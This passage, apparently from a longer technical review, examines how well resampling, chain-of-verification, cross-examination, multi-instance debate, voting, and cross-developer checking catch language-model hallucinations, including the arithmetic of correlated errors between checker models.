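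*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a shorter procedure for single claims. It takes 25 new samples of the whole response, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy of that three-way split. Because entropy measures how much the samples disagree with each other, it is zero whether all 25 support the claim or all 25 contradict it. A variant like this can therefore miss a claim that every sample contradicts. SelfCheckGPT would score that claim as 1 and a claim that every sample supports as 0.

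Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one random sample to the next. They say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. Because semantic entropy outperformed methods that can also detect other kinds of error, they concluded that arbitrary errors were a main category in practice. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it may not hold for models that make fewer arbitrary errors.

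### Errors that repeat every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat their mistakes. They asked nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, questions from a science set and a trivia set. For every wrong greedy answer, they drew 15 more samples. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and inconsistent if any differed.

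Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. The theory of pretraining errors partly explains this. Guesses about facts missing from the training text tend to vary, and fewer facts will be missing for a larger model trained on more text. But a model that repeats a false statement it has read many times is not guessing about a missing fact. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes, but they tested neither.

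They then tested whether existing detectors could distinguish each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across the two question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
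| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was about as good as chance on self-consistent errors, and often worse. A score below 0.5 means that semantic entropy rated the wrong answers as more trustworthy than the right ones. This follows from the definition of a self-consistent error, which requires all 15 samples to agree. The entropy of such an error is therefore almost always close to zero, while some right answers vary a little. The high scores on inconsistent errors are also partly due to selection, because the researchers chose those errors for their variation across samples.

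The results for the other detectors are more informative, because the definition didn't guarantee that they would fail. Asking the model about its own answer did somewhat better than chance. The classifier did best, but it needs labelled examples and access to the numbers inside the model, which users of commercial models don't have. It also did worse, at 0.69 to 0.79, when the researchers trained it on one question set and tested it on the other. Its scores improved when they added a second classifier that read the internal state of a different model, which rarely repeated the first model's self-consistent errors.

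These results also help to interpret the AUROC of 0.790 that semantic entropy scored in 2024. The AUROC for a mixture of error types is the average of the scores for each type, weighted by how common each is. In this experiment, semantic entropy averaged 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. If a fifth of a model's errors were self-consistent, the overall score would be 0.80, close to the 2024 result. If half were, it would be 0.67. A detector's score can therefore fall as models improve, because the errors it can find become a smaller share of the total.

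An error counts as self-consistent only if all 15 samples agree, which is a strict test. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, all 15 samples will match only about 21% of the time, so most such errors count as inconsistent even though they would win almost any vote. In the 100-question example, only about two of the ten stubborn errors would qualify as self-consistent. The test is looser in another respect, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes repetition more likely than the setting of 1.0 that Manakul and colleagues used. Some of the self-consistent errors might have varied at a higher temperature.

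### Evidence from newer models

Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 date from 2024 and are much weaker than current models. The two-run check by Kalai and colleagues gives some evidence about the leading models of late 2025. The figures below are calculated from its SimpleQA results.

| | Wrong, share of answers given in one run | Wrong, share of answers given after the check | Share of wrong answers that passed the check |
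|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 13% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 25% | 32% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 37% | 67% |

When two runs agreed, the answer was still wrong between 13% and 37% of the time. Two runs aren't enough to show that the model would keep repeating an error. If every wrong answer had the same one-in-three chance of being repeated, a third run would expose most of the errors that two runs missed. But if the model repeated a third of its wrong answers every time, more runs would expose none of those. The results are consistent with either case or a mixture of the two.

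Claude Opus 4.5 stands out because two-thirds of its wrong answers passed the check. It also declined a third of the questions in a single run, far more than the other three models. It may have been declining many of the questions on which its answers vary, which would leave fewer errors for a second run to catch. If so, resampling will help less as developers train models to abstain, though one model is weak evidence of a trend.

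Agreement between a model's answers is still a better guide to their accuracy than the confidence the model states. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, using three sets of open-ended questions and commercial models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral families. They grouped sampled answers by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Agreement had a lower calibration error than stated confidence on most combinations of model and question set.

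They also found a flaw in the usual way of measuring agreement, which uses the same samples to choose the answer and to measure how common it is. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. In five samples, the more common answer must appear at least three times, and on average it makes up 69% of the samples, so the model looks fairly confident even though it favours neither answer. Choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in another fixes this. The two methods give nearly the same result on easy questions and diverge on hard ones, so a large gap between them is a sign that the question is hard.

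Neither method can detect a fixed error, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of consistency, on November 24, 2026. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The test has 544 prompts that most people can answer easily, in 136 families of four closely related items. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

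The researchers tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly in a single attempt. When one success in four attempts was enough, these five passed every family of prompts. When they had to answer every prompt in a family correctly in every attempt, they passed 85.8% of families on average, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between these last two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

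*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The best model failed about one family in 13, and a single wrong answer is enough to fail a family. Its share of wrong answers is therefore much smaller than the article suggests when it says the model still gets about one easy question in 13 wrong.

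Each family has four prompts, each attempted four times, which gives 16 answers. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were random, it would get all 16 right in 61% of families. The best five models did so in 85.8% of families, so their errors were concentrated in relatively few families. This resembles the 100-question example, where the model is reliable on most questions and has trouble with a minority.

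The average scores don't show whether a vote would fix these errors, because that depends on how the errors are spread across the prompts in each family. At 97% accuracy, a model makes about 65 errors in the whole test, spread over about 19 failed families, or three to four per family. A vote would correct every error if those in each family fell on different prompts, but it would usually fail if a family's errors all fell on one prompt, because most attempts at that prompt would be wrong.

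The test exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts and a failure would look absurd. It is also mainly a test of vision. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text and symbols. Miscounting the mugs in an image is a different failure from misremembering a date, so the results are weak evidence about closed-book hallucination.

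Small inconsistencies matter more when a model works through a long task unsupervised. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them, a 23-step task will fail slightly more than half the time. Repeating each step and taking a vote would help if the failures are random, but it would do little for a step that the model gets wrong in most attempts.

### Parallel runs as a product

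ChatGPT users can buy extra parallel computation through gpt-5-thinking-pro, the successor to o3 Pro, without setting up any voting themselves. OpenAI did not run its safety evaluations, including the hallucination tests, on this setting because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results strong proxies.

The assumption is plausible for some safety tests, such as whether a model refuses a harmful request. It is less convincing for hallucination, where combining runs can change the rate greatly, as Kalai and colleagues' two-run check did for GPT-5. But that check let the model decline to answer. A plain vote always returns an answer, so it would probably reduce errors by much less.

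OpenAI's description of gpt-5-thinking-pro does not specify how the setting combines its parallel work, so the single-run figures are an uncertain guide to its rate, which is probably somewhat lower. If the setting works like a vote, the remaining errors will tend to be those that most runs share, and a user who asks the same question again will usually get the same wrong answer.

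## One instance reviewing another's answer

In a vote, instances don't see each other's answers. In other methods, a reviewer instance checks an answer for mistakes, or several instances read each other's answers and revise their own. A reviewer could in principle catch an error that every sample repeats, because it can answer a different question from the one that produced the error.

### Checking a draft with new questions

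Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own draft in four steps:

1. Draft an answer.
2. Write questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. Answer those questions.
4. Rewrite the draft, removing or correcting whatever the new answers contradict.

In the paper's main example, someone asks for politicians born in New York City, and the model's draft answer includes Hillary Clinton. The model then writes the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and answers, correctly, that she was born in Chicago. That contradicts the draft, so the model leaves her out of the final list.

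The model could already recall Clinton's birthplace, but to write the list it had to go from a city to people, and she is a well-known New York politician. The checking question goes from a person to a birthplace, which is probably easier because biographies are written in that order. On a set of similar list questions, only about 17% of the names Llama 65B gave were right, but it answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly.

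The model should not see the draft while it answers the checking questions. A language model continues the text it is given, so a draft that calls Clinton a native New Yorker makes the model more likely to repeat the claim. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on biographies written by Llama 65B. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| | Facts that were correct | Facts per biography | Correct facts | False facts |
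|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Checked with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Checked with the draft hidden | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Draft hidden, then compared with each answer in a separate step | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Hiding the draft added about three points, and the separate comparison added nearly eight. The full method removed half of the false facts while losing only half a correct fact per biography. On the list questions, it lost a larger share of the correct answers. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but correct names also fell by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

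A yes-or-no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" partly defeats the purpose of hiding the draft, because it shows the model the false claim again. On a harder set of list questions, 22% of the final names were right with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

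The comparison step can also raise false alarms. In the paper's example of this step, a draft mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845, and a checking answer gives 1836 as the year Texas seceded from Mexico. The paper treats these as inconsistent, but both dates are correct because they refer to different events.

### Cross-examination

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, adapted cross-examination from the courtroom. One instance, the examiner, questions another instance about a claim it has made. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before ruling the claim correct or incorrect. For example, an instance claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks it who the god of marriage is, it answers Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the original claim.

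When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it was sure, it rejected only 18% to 36% of its false claims, depending on the question set. They then had ChatGPT cross-examine itself three times on each claim and took the majority verdict, which caught 76% to 84% of the false claims. Of the claims this method rejected, 82% to 87% were false.

On the hardest question set, 54% of ChatGPT's claims were false, and the results imply that the examiner also rejected about 15% of the true ones. As with SelfCheckGPT, these false alarms would make up a much larger share of rejections if the model made fewer errors.

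### Debate

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several instances answer the same question separately. Each instance then read the others' answers and reasoning and wrote an updated answer, and the process repeated. In one example, two instances calculate how many gems are in a treasure chest. One answers 225 and the other answers 595, which is correct. After reading the correct solution, the first instance changes its answer to 560, and then to 595 in the next round.

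Their main tests used three instances of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate.

| | One instance | One instance reviewing itself | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School maths | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | 57.7% | – | 71.1% |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0% | 68.3% | – | 73.8% |

Debate did best on every test, and sometimes reached the right answer after every instance had started with a wrong one. In biographies, the instances tended to disagree about facts they were unsure of and to leave those facts out. But Du and colleagues reported no voting results for the two factual tests, and their debates used nine responses per question, while the vote used three.

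### Self-correction without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their own answers and try again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On closed-book questions, its accuracy stayed at 49% after one review and fell to 43% after two, though that test had only 100 questions.

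Earlier papers had reported large gains because they used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. The model revised only wrong answers, so it could never change a right one. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key, but fell to 38.1% after one review without it.

Another reported gain came from an incomplete first prompt. The task was to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given words, but only the review prompt made clear that every word had to appear. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, the model used 82% of the words without a review and 75% with one.

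Whether a review raises accuracy depends on how many wrong answers there are to fix:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × chance of fixing a wrong answer) − (share right × chance of spoiling a right one)

GPT-4 got 95.5% of the school maths problems right before review. Even a reviewer that fixed every mistake would have lowered its accuracy if it also made more than 4.7% of the right answers wrong. So a review that helped a weak model can harm a better one, and as error rates fall, reviewers have to make far fewer right answers wrong to avoid lowering accuracy.

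In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five instances of GPT-4o. On 1,040 questions where the five disagreed, the researchers asked each instance to reconsider without seeing the other answers. The instances changed 37% of their answers. They abandoned 24% of their right answers and corrected 22% of their wrong ones (calculated from the published counts). Accuracy still rose from 37% to 42%, because most of the original answers were wrong. Among the other models, the share of answers changed ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

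### Debate against a vote

Huang and colleagues also repeated Du and colleagues' debate on the full set of school maths problems, using the same prompts and a similar version of ChatGPT. They compared the debate with votes among the same number of responses. A single response was right 76.7% of the time.

| Responses per question | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
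| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

The debate did only slightly better than a vote among three answers and clearly worse than a vote among nine. Most of its advantage over a single instance seems to have come from having several answers to choose from.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared voting with debate among five instances of a small open model on seven test sets. For Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. The vote also took much less computation, since it used only the five opening answers and the debates added at least five more.

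Most of the vote's average lead with Qwen came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and that same debate scored 76%. Without arithmetic, the two were level with Qwen, at about 73%, and the vote still led by two points with Llama. On questions from medical exams, which are closer to factual recall, debate was slightly better with Qwen and slightly worse with Llama. These results are good evidence that debate adds little beyond the vote, but not that it is always worse.

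### Why discussion may not favour the truth

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation that treats each instance as keeping a tally for every possible answer and choosing an answer with probability proportional to its tally. When an instance reads the others' answers, it adds one to the matching tally for each answer it reads.

Suppose five identical instances each start with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of their five answers will be right and two wrong. If each instance counts all five, its own included, the tallies become 6 and 4, which is still 60%. In a particular debate, four of the answers may be right, which raises the figure to 70%, or only two, which lowers it to 50%. These cases balance out. If *p*ₜ is an instance's chance of being right after round *t*, then:

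expected value of *p*ₜ, given everything up to round *t* − 1 = *p*ₜ₋₁

A quantity with this property is a martingale. Discussion moves it up or down in each case but not on average.

A vote, by contrast, raises accuracy. In this example, a vote on the opening answers is right 68.3% of the time. If the instances debate for one round before voting, accuracy falls slightly, to 66.7%, because they have all read the same five answers and are more likely to be wrong on the same questions.

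The argument's weak point is its assumption that the instances count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. This makes a right answer no more persuasive than a wrong one, and the conclusion follows almost directly. The theorem shows that debate can work only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues found that the instances' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round, which suggests that right answers were not more persuasive among these small models.

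Hao and colleagues found an advantage for right answers. After adjusting for how many peers agreed with each instance at the start, 33% of the instances that started out wrong and had at least one peer with the right answer switched to it after seeing their peers' answers, compared with 24% of initially right instances that switched to a wrong answer. But about half of the wrong instances that had not changed their answers on their own had no peer with the right answer.

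Instances became more accurate individually when they read each other's reasoning, but their final vote was no more accurate than when each had reconsidered alone. Over all 4,900 questions, a vote on the opening answers was right 76.2% of the time. Votes taken after each instance had reconsidered alone and after a full exchange of reasoning were both right 77.35% of the time, though the exchange used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

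### More roles or a larger model

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) compared several ways of using extra computation to check a claim. The test used 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. For each claim, every procedure received the same packet of evidence and could not search for more, so a better result had to come from better reading or judgement. Each packet mixed the evidence for that claim with passages written about other claims, and the verdict could be "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence".

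The most elaborate procedure, the Tribunal, divides the work among several instances. An advocate and a challenger each propose findings with supporting quotations, and ordinary code checks that the quotations appear in the packet. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing which side it is supposed to support. The code accepts a finding only if the auditor interprets the quotation the same way as the instance that proposed the finding, and it gives no verdict if no finding survives.

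| | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge with 9 billion parameters | 186 | 3,754 |
| Vote of five runs of that judge | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal of the same model | 164 | 17,244 |
| Judge, overruled whenever the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |
| One judge with 27 billion parameters | 156 | 3,824 |

The Tribunal did badly on its own because it reached no verdict on almost half of the claims. When used to check the judge's verdicts, it corrected 16 wrong ones but overturned seven right ones. This helped about as much as taking a vote, at a similar cost.

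The advocate and the challenger had little influence on the result. Using a different model for these roles changed whether the verdict was correct in 8% to 10% of cases, about as much as shuffling the evidence did for a single judge. Changing the size of the auditor model did so in about 20% of cases. Despite its several roles, the Tribunal worked much like a second judge reading one quotation at a time. Using an auditor from another developer made no clear difference.

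The poor result for the larger judge is harder to interpret. It was right in 81% of the cases it decided, compared with 75% for the smaller judge, but it decided far fewer cases. One claim named two men who had been jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't include the names, so the larger judge did not confirm the claim. The fact-checkers had labelled the claim "supported", so this counted as an error. Pavlíček and colleagues had also developed the prompt with the smaller model, compressed all the models and switched their reasoning off. The study is therefore weak evidence against larger reviewers in general, but fairly good evidence that extra roles are no better than a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

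### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer instance has the same weights as the instance that wrote the answer, so it often makes the same factual errors. Cohen and colleagues read 96 cross-examinations and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the other instance had also answered some of its questions wrongly. For example, one instance claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, then repeated this under questioning and added that three edges meet at each corner. Both answers describe a cube, so they were consistent with each other and the questioning exposed no contradiction. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly warns that chain-of-verification without outside data may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering.

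Reviewers also miss more errors in polished work. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), 15 models checked answers from 15 models and caught far fewer of the stronger models' mistakes. Weak models contradict themselves more often than strong ones, which gives a checker something to notice. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked each other's solutions to very difficult maths problems. All three found errors more easily in the solutions by Claude, the weakest of them, and Gemini caught the smallest share of errors when checking its own work.

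A well-argued wrong answer can also mislead an instance that the answer alone would not. In 487 cases in Hao and colleagues' experiment, an instance kept its answer after seeing its peers' answers but switched to one of theirs after reading their reasoning. It went from right to wrong in 166 of these cases and from wrong to right in 146.

Models also seem to favour their own text. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had models choose between their own answer and another model's without telling them who wrote which. When only the other answer was right, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own 86% of the time on maths problems and 73% of the time on exam questions. Most of its preference for itself was justified, however. On the maths problems, when exactly one answer was right and it chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time.

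A model's apparent preference for its own answers may come more from the difficulty of the question than from favouritism. A model that got a question wrong is likely to be a poor judge of any answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies of self-preference and added comparisons in which neither answer was the judge's own. On average, the judge's uncertainty explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Either way, the reviewer approves the wrong answer, so the result is much the same for someone relying on it.

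In another kind of test, who appears to have written a text does seem to matter. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often failed to correct an error in their own output that they did correct when it came from a user. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average rate of this failure at 64.5% across 14 open models, and adding "Wait" after the error cut that rate by 89.3%. Results were more encouraging in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, where Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted slips into open models' reasoning and the models often corrected them unprompted. These results suggest that models can correct many such errors but don't do so reliably. Starting a new instance and presenting the draft as someone else's work probably helps, though a date the model has learned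 wrongly is harder to notice than a slip in a calculation.

Seeing other instances' answers can lead a correct instance to abandon its own. To separate this effect from changes an instance would make on its own, Hao and colleagues looked only at instances that had kept their answer when they reconsidered alone. Of these, 29% switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers without any reasoning. They went from wrong to right in 349 cases, from right to wrong in 295, and from one wrong answer to another in 316. Accuracy depended heavily on how many peers were right. When the researchers chose the peers' answers themselves, instances were right 14% of the time if one of four peers was right, 61% if two were, and 89% if three were.

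Other studies found the same weakness. In *SLMJury* (2026), three instances of the small model Qwen3-4B debated whether answers were correct. When they disagreed at the start, the wrong ones persuaded the correct one in 35% to 40% of cases. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that instances in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time, but that weaker models tended to give in to an incorrect majority. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), telling instances that they would earn a reward for correct answers did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong, and in many cases the switches became more common.

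Agreement between instances after a debate is poor evidence that their answer is right. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) followed 1,963 questions on which the instances had disagreed at first. After three rounds, they all agreed on a wrong answer to 24% of them. A vote on the opening answers would at least have recorded the disagreement, which could have prompted a user to look the answer up.

### When a review helps

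Review works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a survey that found no fair demonstration of models correcting themselves without outside feedback, except on tasks of this kind. One example is listing politicians by birthplace, because a model can check each birthplace separately. Another is comparing an answer with a document, which is how the models in Zyskind's study recognised most of their own overstatements.

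Reasoning at length before giving a verdict also helps. Chen and colleagues found that it made models less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Feedback from outside the model, such as a search result or the output of a program, helps more reliably because it can contain information the model did not have.

A reviewing instance has difficulty checking a single obscure fact. If a model has learned the wrong birthday for someone, the obvious check is to ask for the birthday again, and a new instance of the model will probably give the same wrong answer.

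## Mistakes shared by models from different developers

When new instances of a model keep repeating its mistakes, a model from another developer can catch some of them, because it has different weights and at least partly different training data. But models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes, so they catch far fewer of each other's errors than they would if their errors were unrelated.

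### How often two checkers accept the same false claim

Suppose two models judge the same set of false claims. The first wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of them, and the second a share *p*₂. If their errors are unrelated, both models accept the same claim in *p*₁*p*₂ of cases. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) works out what happens when the errors are related.

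Score each model 1 for a claim it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. Its average score is then *p*, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The correlation *ρ* between the two models' scores is, by definition, the share of claims both accept, minus *p*₁*p*₂, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

share of false claims both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

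If each model accepts 10% of false claims, *p*₁*p*₂ is 1% and the product of the standard deviations is 9%. At a correlation of 0.36, the share of false claims that both models accept is 1% + 0.36 × 9%, or about 4.2%. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

| Error rate of each checker | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.26 | Correlation of 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8.2% | 9.8% |
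| 10% | 1% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 2% | 0.04% | 0.55% | 0.75% |

Correlation matters more as models become more accurate. If two checkers with 2% error rates made unrelated errors, each would miss one in 50 of the other's errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, each would miss more than one in three.

Accuracy still matters. Replacing two checkers that have 10% error rates with two that have 5% error rates, at the same correlation of 0.36, lowers the shared errors from 4.2% to 2.0%. That is a bigger gain than reducing the original pair's correlation to 0.26. Two checkers also can't jointly accept more false claims than the more accurate one accepts alone. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the shared errors would be 0.5% if the checkers' errors were unrelated, and 5% at most.

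### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, compared more than 350 models. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

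After allowing for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. Accuracy had a much larger effect on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. Pairing two strong models from different companies may therefore give less variety than pairing two mediocre models from the same company.

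Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement that the models' accuracy would produce by itself:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

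A score of zero means the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also registers near-ties. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

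Part of this trend may come from the tests. A model that is fairly accurate on a subject can rule out the implausible options, so when it errs, it tends to pick the most plausible wrong one, as other good models do. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two models that both give the right answer would appear to share an error. Such cases make up a larger share of apparent errors for more accurate models.

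Models can also agree because they prefer certain answer letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest pattern shared across 24 models, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain letters. The models kept favoring the same letters when the answer options were rotated. But this finding depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller pattern remained without it. Letter preferences therefore seem unlikely to explain the agreement among hundreds of models.

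The models in both large studies date from early 2025 at the latest. In a small test with newer models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten of the 14 questions both missed, and the same one as Claude Opus 4.7 on six of 12. Ding estimated that the models' preferences for certain answer letters would alone produce agreement on 27% to 38% of the questions both missed, compared with the 50% to 71% observed.

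The models were also consistent in these shared errors. GPT-4.1 gave its usual answer in about 85% of repeated samples and the Claude models in about 78%, so resampling would often have missed the errors. But the counts are very small, and the result for Opus could be chance. Ding also suspects that a few questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

### Pairing models from different families

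Gorbett and colleagues tested directly whether a checker from another family lets fewer false claims through. They used 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, from five families including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Every model judged the same true and false claims from five datasets.

The comparison between families uses classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from a model's internal state rather than its written answers. One kind uses the difference between the average internal states for true and false claims, and the other uses logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions.

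| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages: error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Difference of averages: false claims both accept | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression: error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression: false claims both accept | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation under both classifiers, but joint acceptance of false claims rose slightly with logistic regression and fell by only a point with the other classifier. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those two models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, joint acceptance was the same within and across families with logistic regression, and still about a point lower across families with the other classifier.

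The benefit was so small because about half of the joint acceptance came from the formula's *p*₁*p*₂ term, which doesn't depend on correlation. The reduction in correlation lowered joint acceptance by about one percentage point, while the rate for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Whether two models come from different families is therefore a poor predictor of how well one will check the other.

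This result may not carry over to models that make few errors, because correlation accounts for nearly all of their shared errors. The same reduction in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, would remove about a sixth of the shared errors at a 20% error rate and about a quarter at 2%. That would be useful, but most of the shared errors would remain.

On average, a second model's classifier caught only about 40% of the errors made by the more accurate one in the pair. The models' written yes-or-no answers did worse. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted them to say "yes" as often as the classifiers did, two models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for the difference-of-averages classifier. The classifiers' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers, so the classifiers did better because they were more accurate.

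These claims came from fixed datasets. In ordinary cross-checking, one model writes the claims and another judges them, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated in that case.

### A test with contradictory claims

Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing which claims are false, and people who use models to check facts usually don't know that. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true. In one pair, the claims are that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger.

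Each model judges the two claims separately. A model that accepts both contradicts itself, so it must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and even someone who knows no arithmetic could tell. The share of pairs where both models accept both claims is a lower bound on the share of false claims that both accept.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the test detects six shared errors. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and, without an answer key, look the same as correct ones.

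The test is therefore weakest against errors that the models have learned as facts. If two models have learned that someone was born in March when she was born in May, both will accept the statement that she was born in March and reject its negation, so the test will find nothing wrong. A checker trained to be consistent will rarely contradict itself, so most of its remaining errors will be of this kind.

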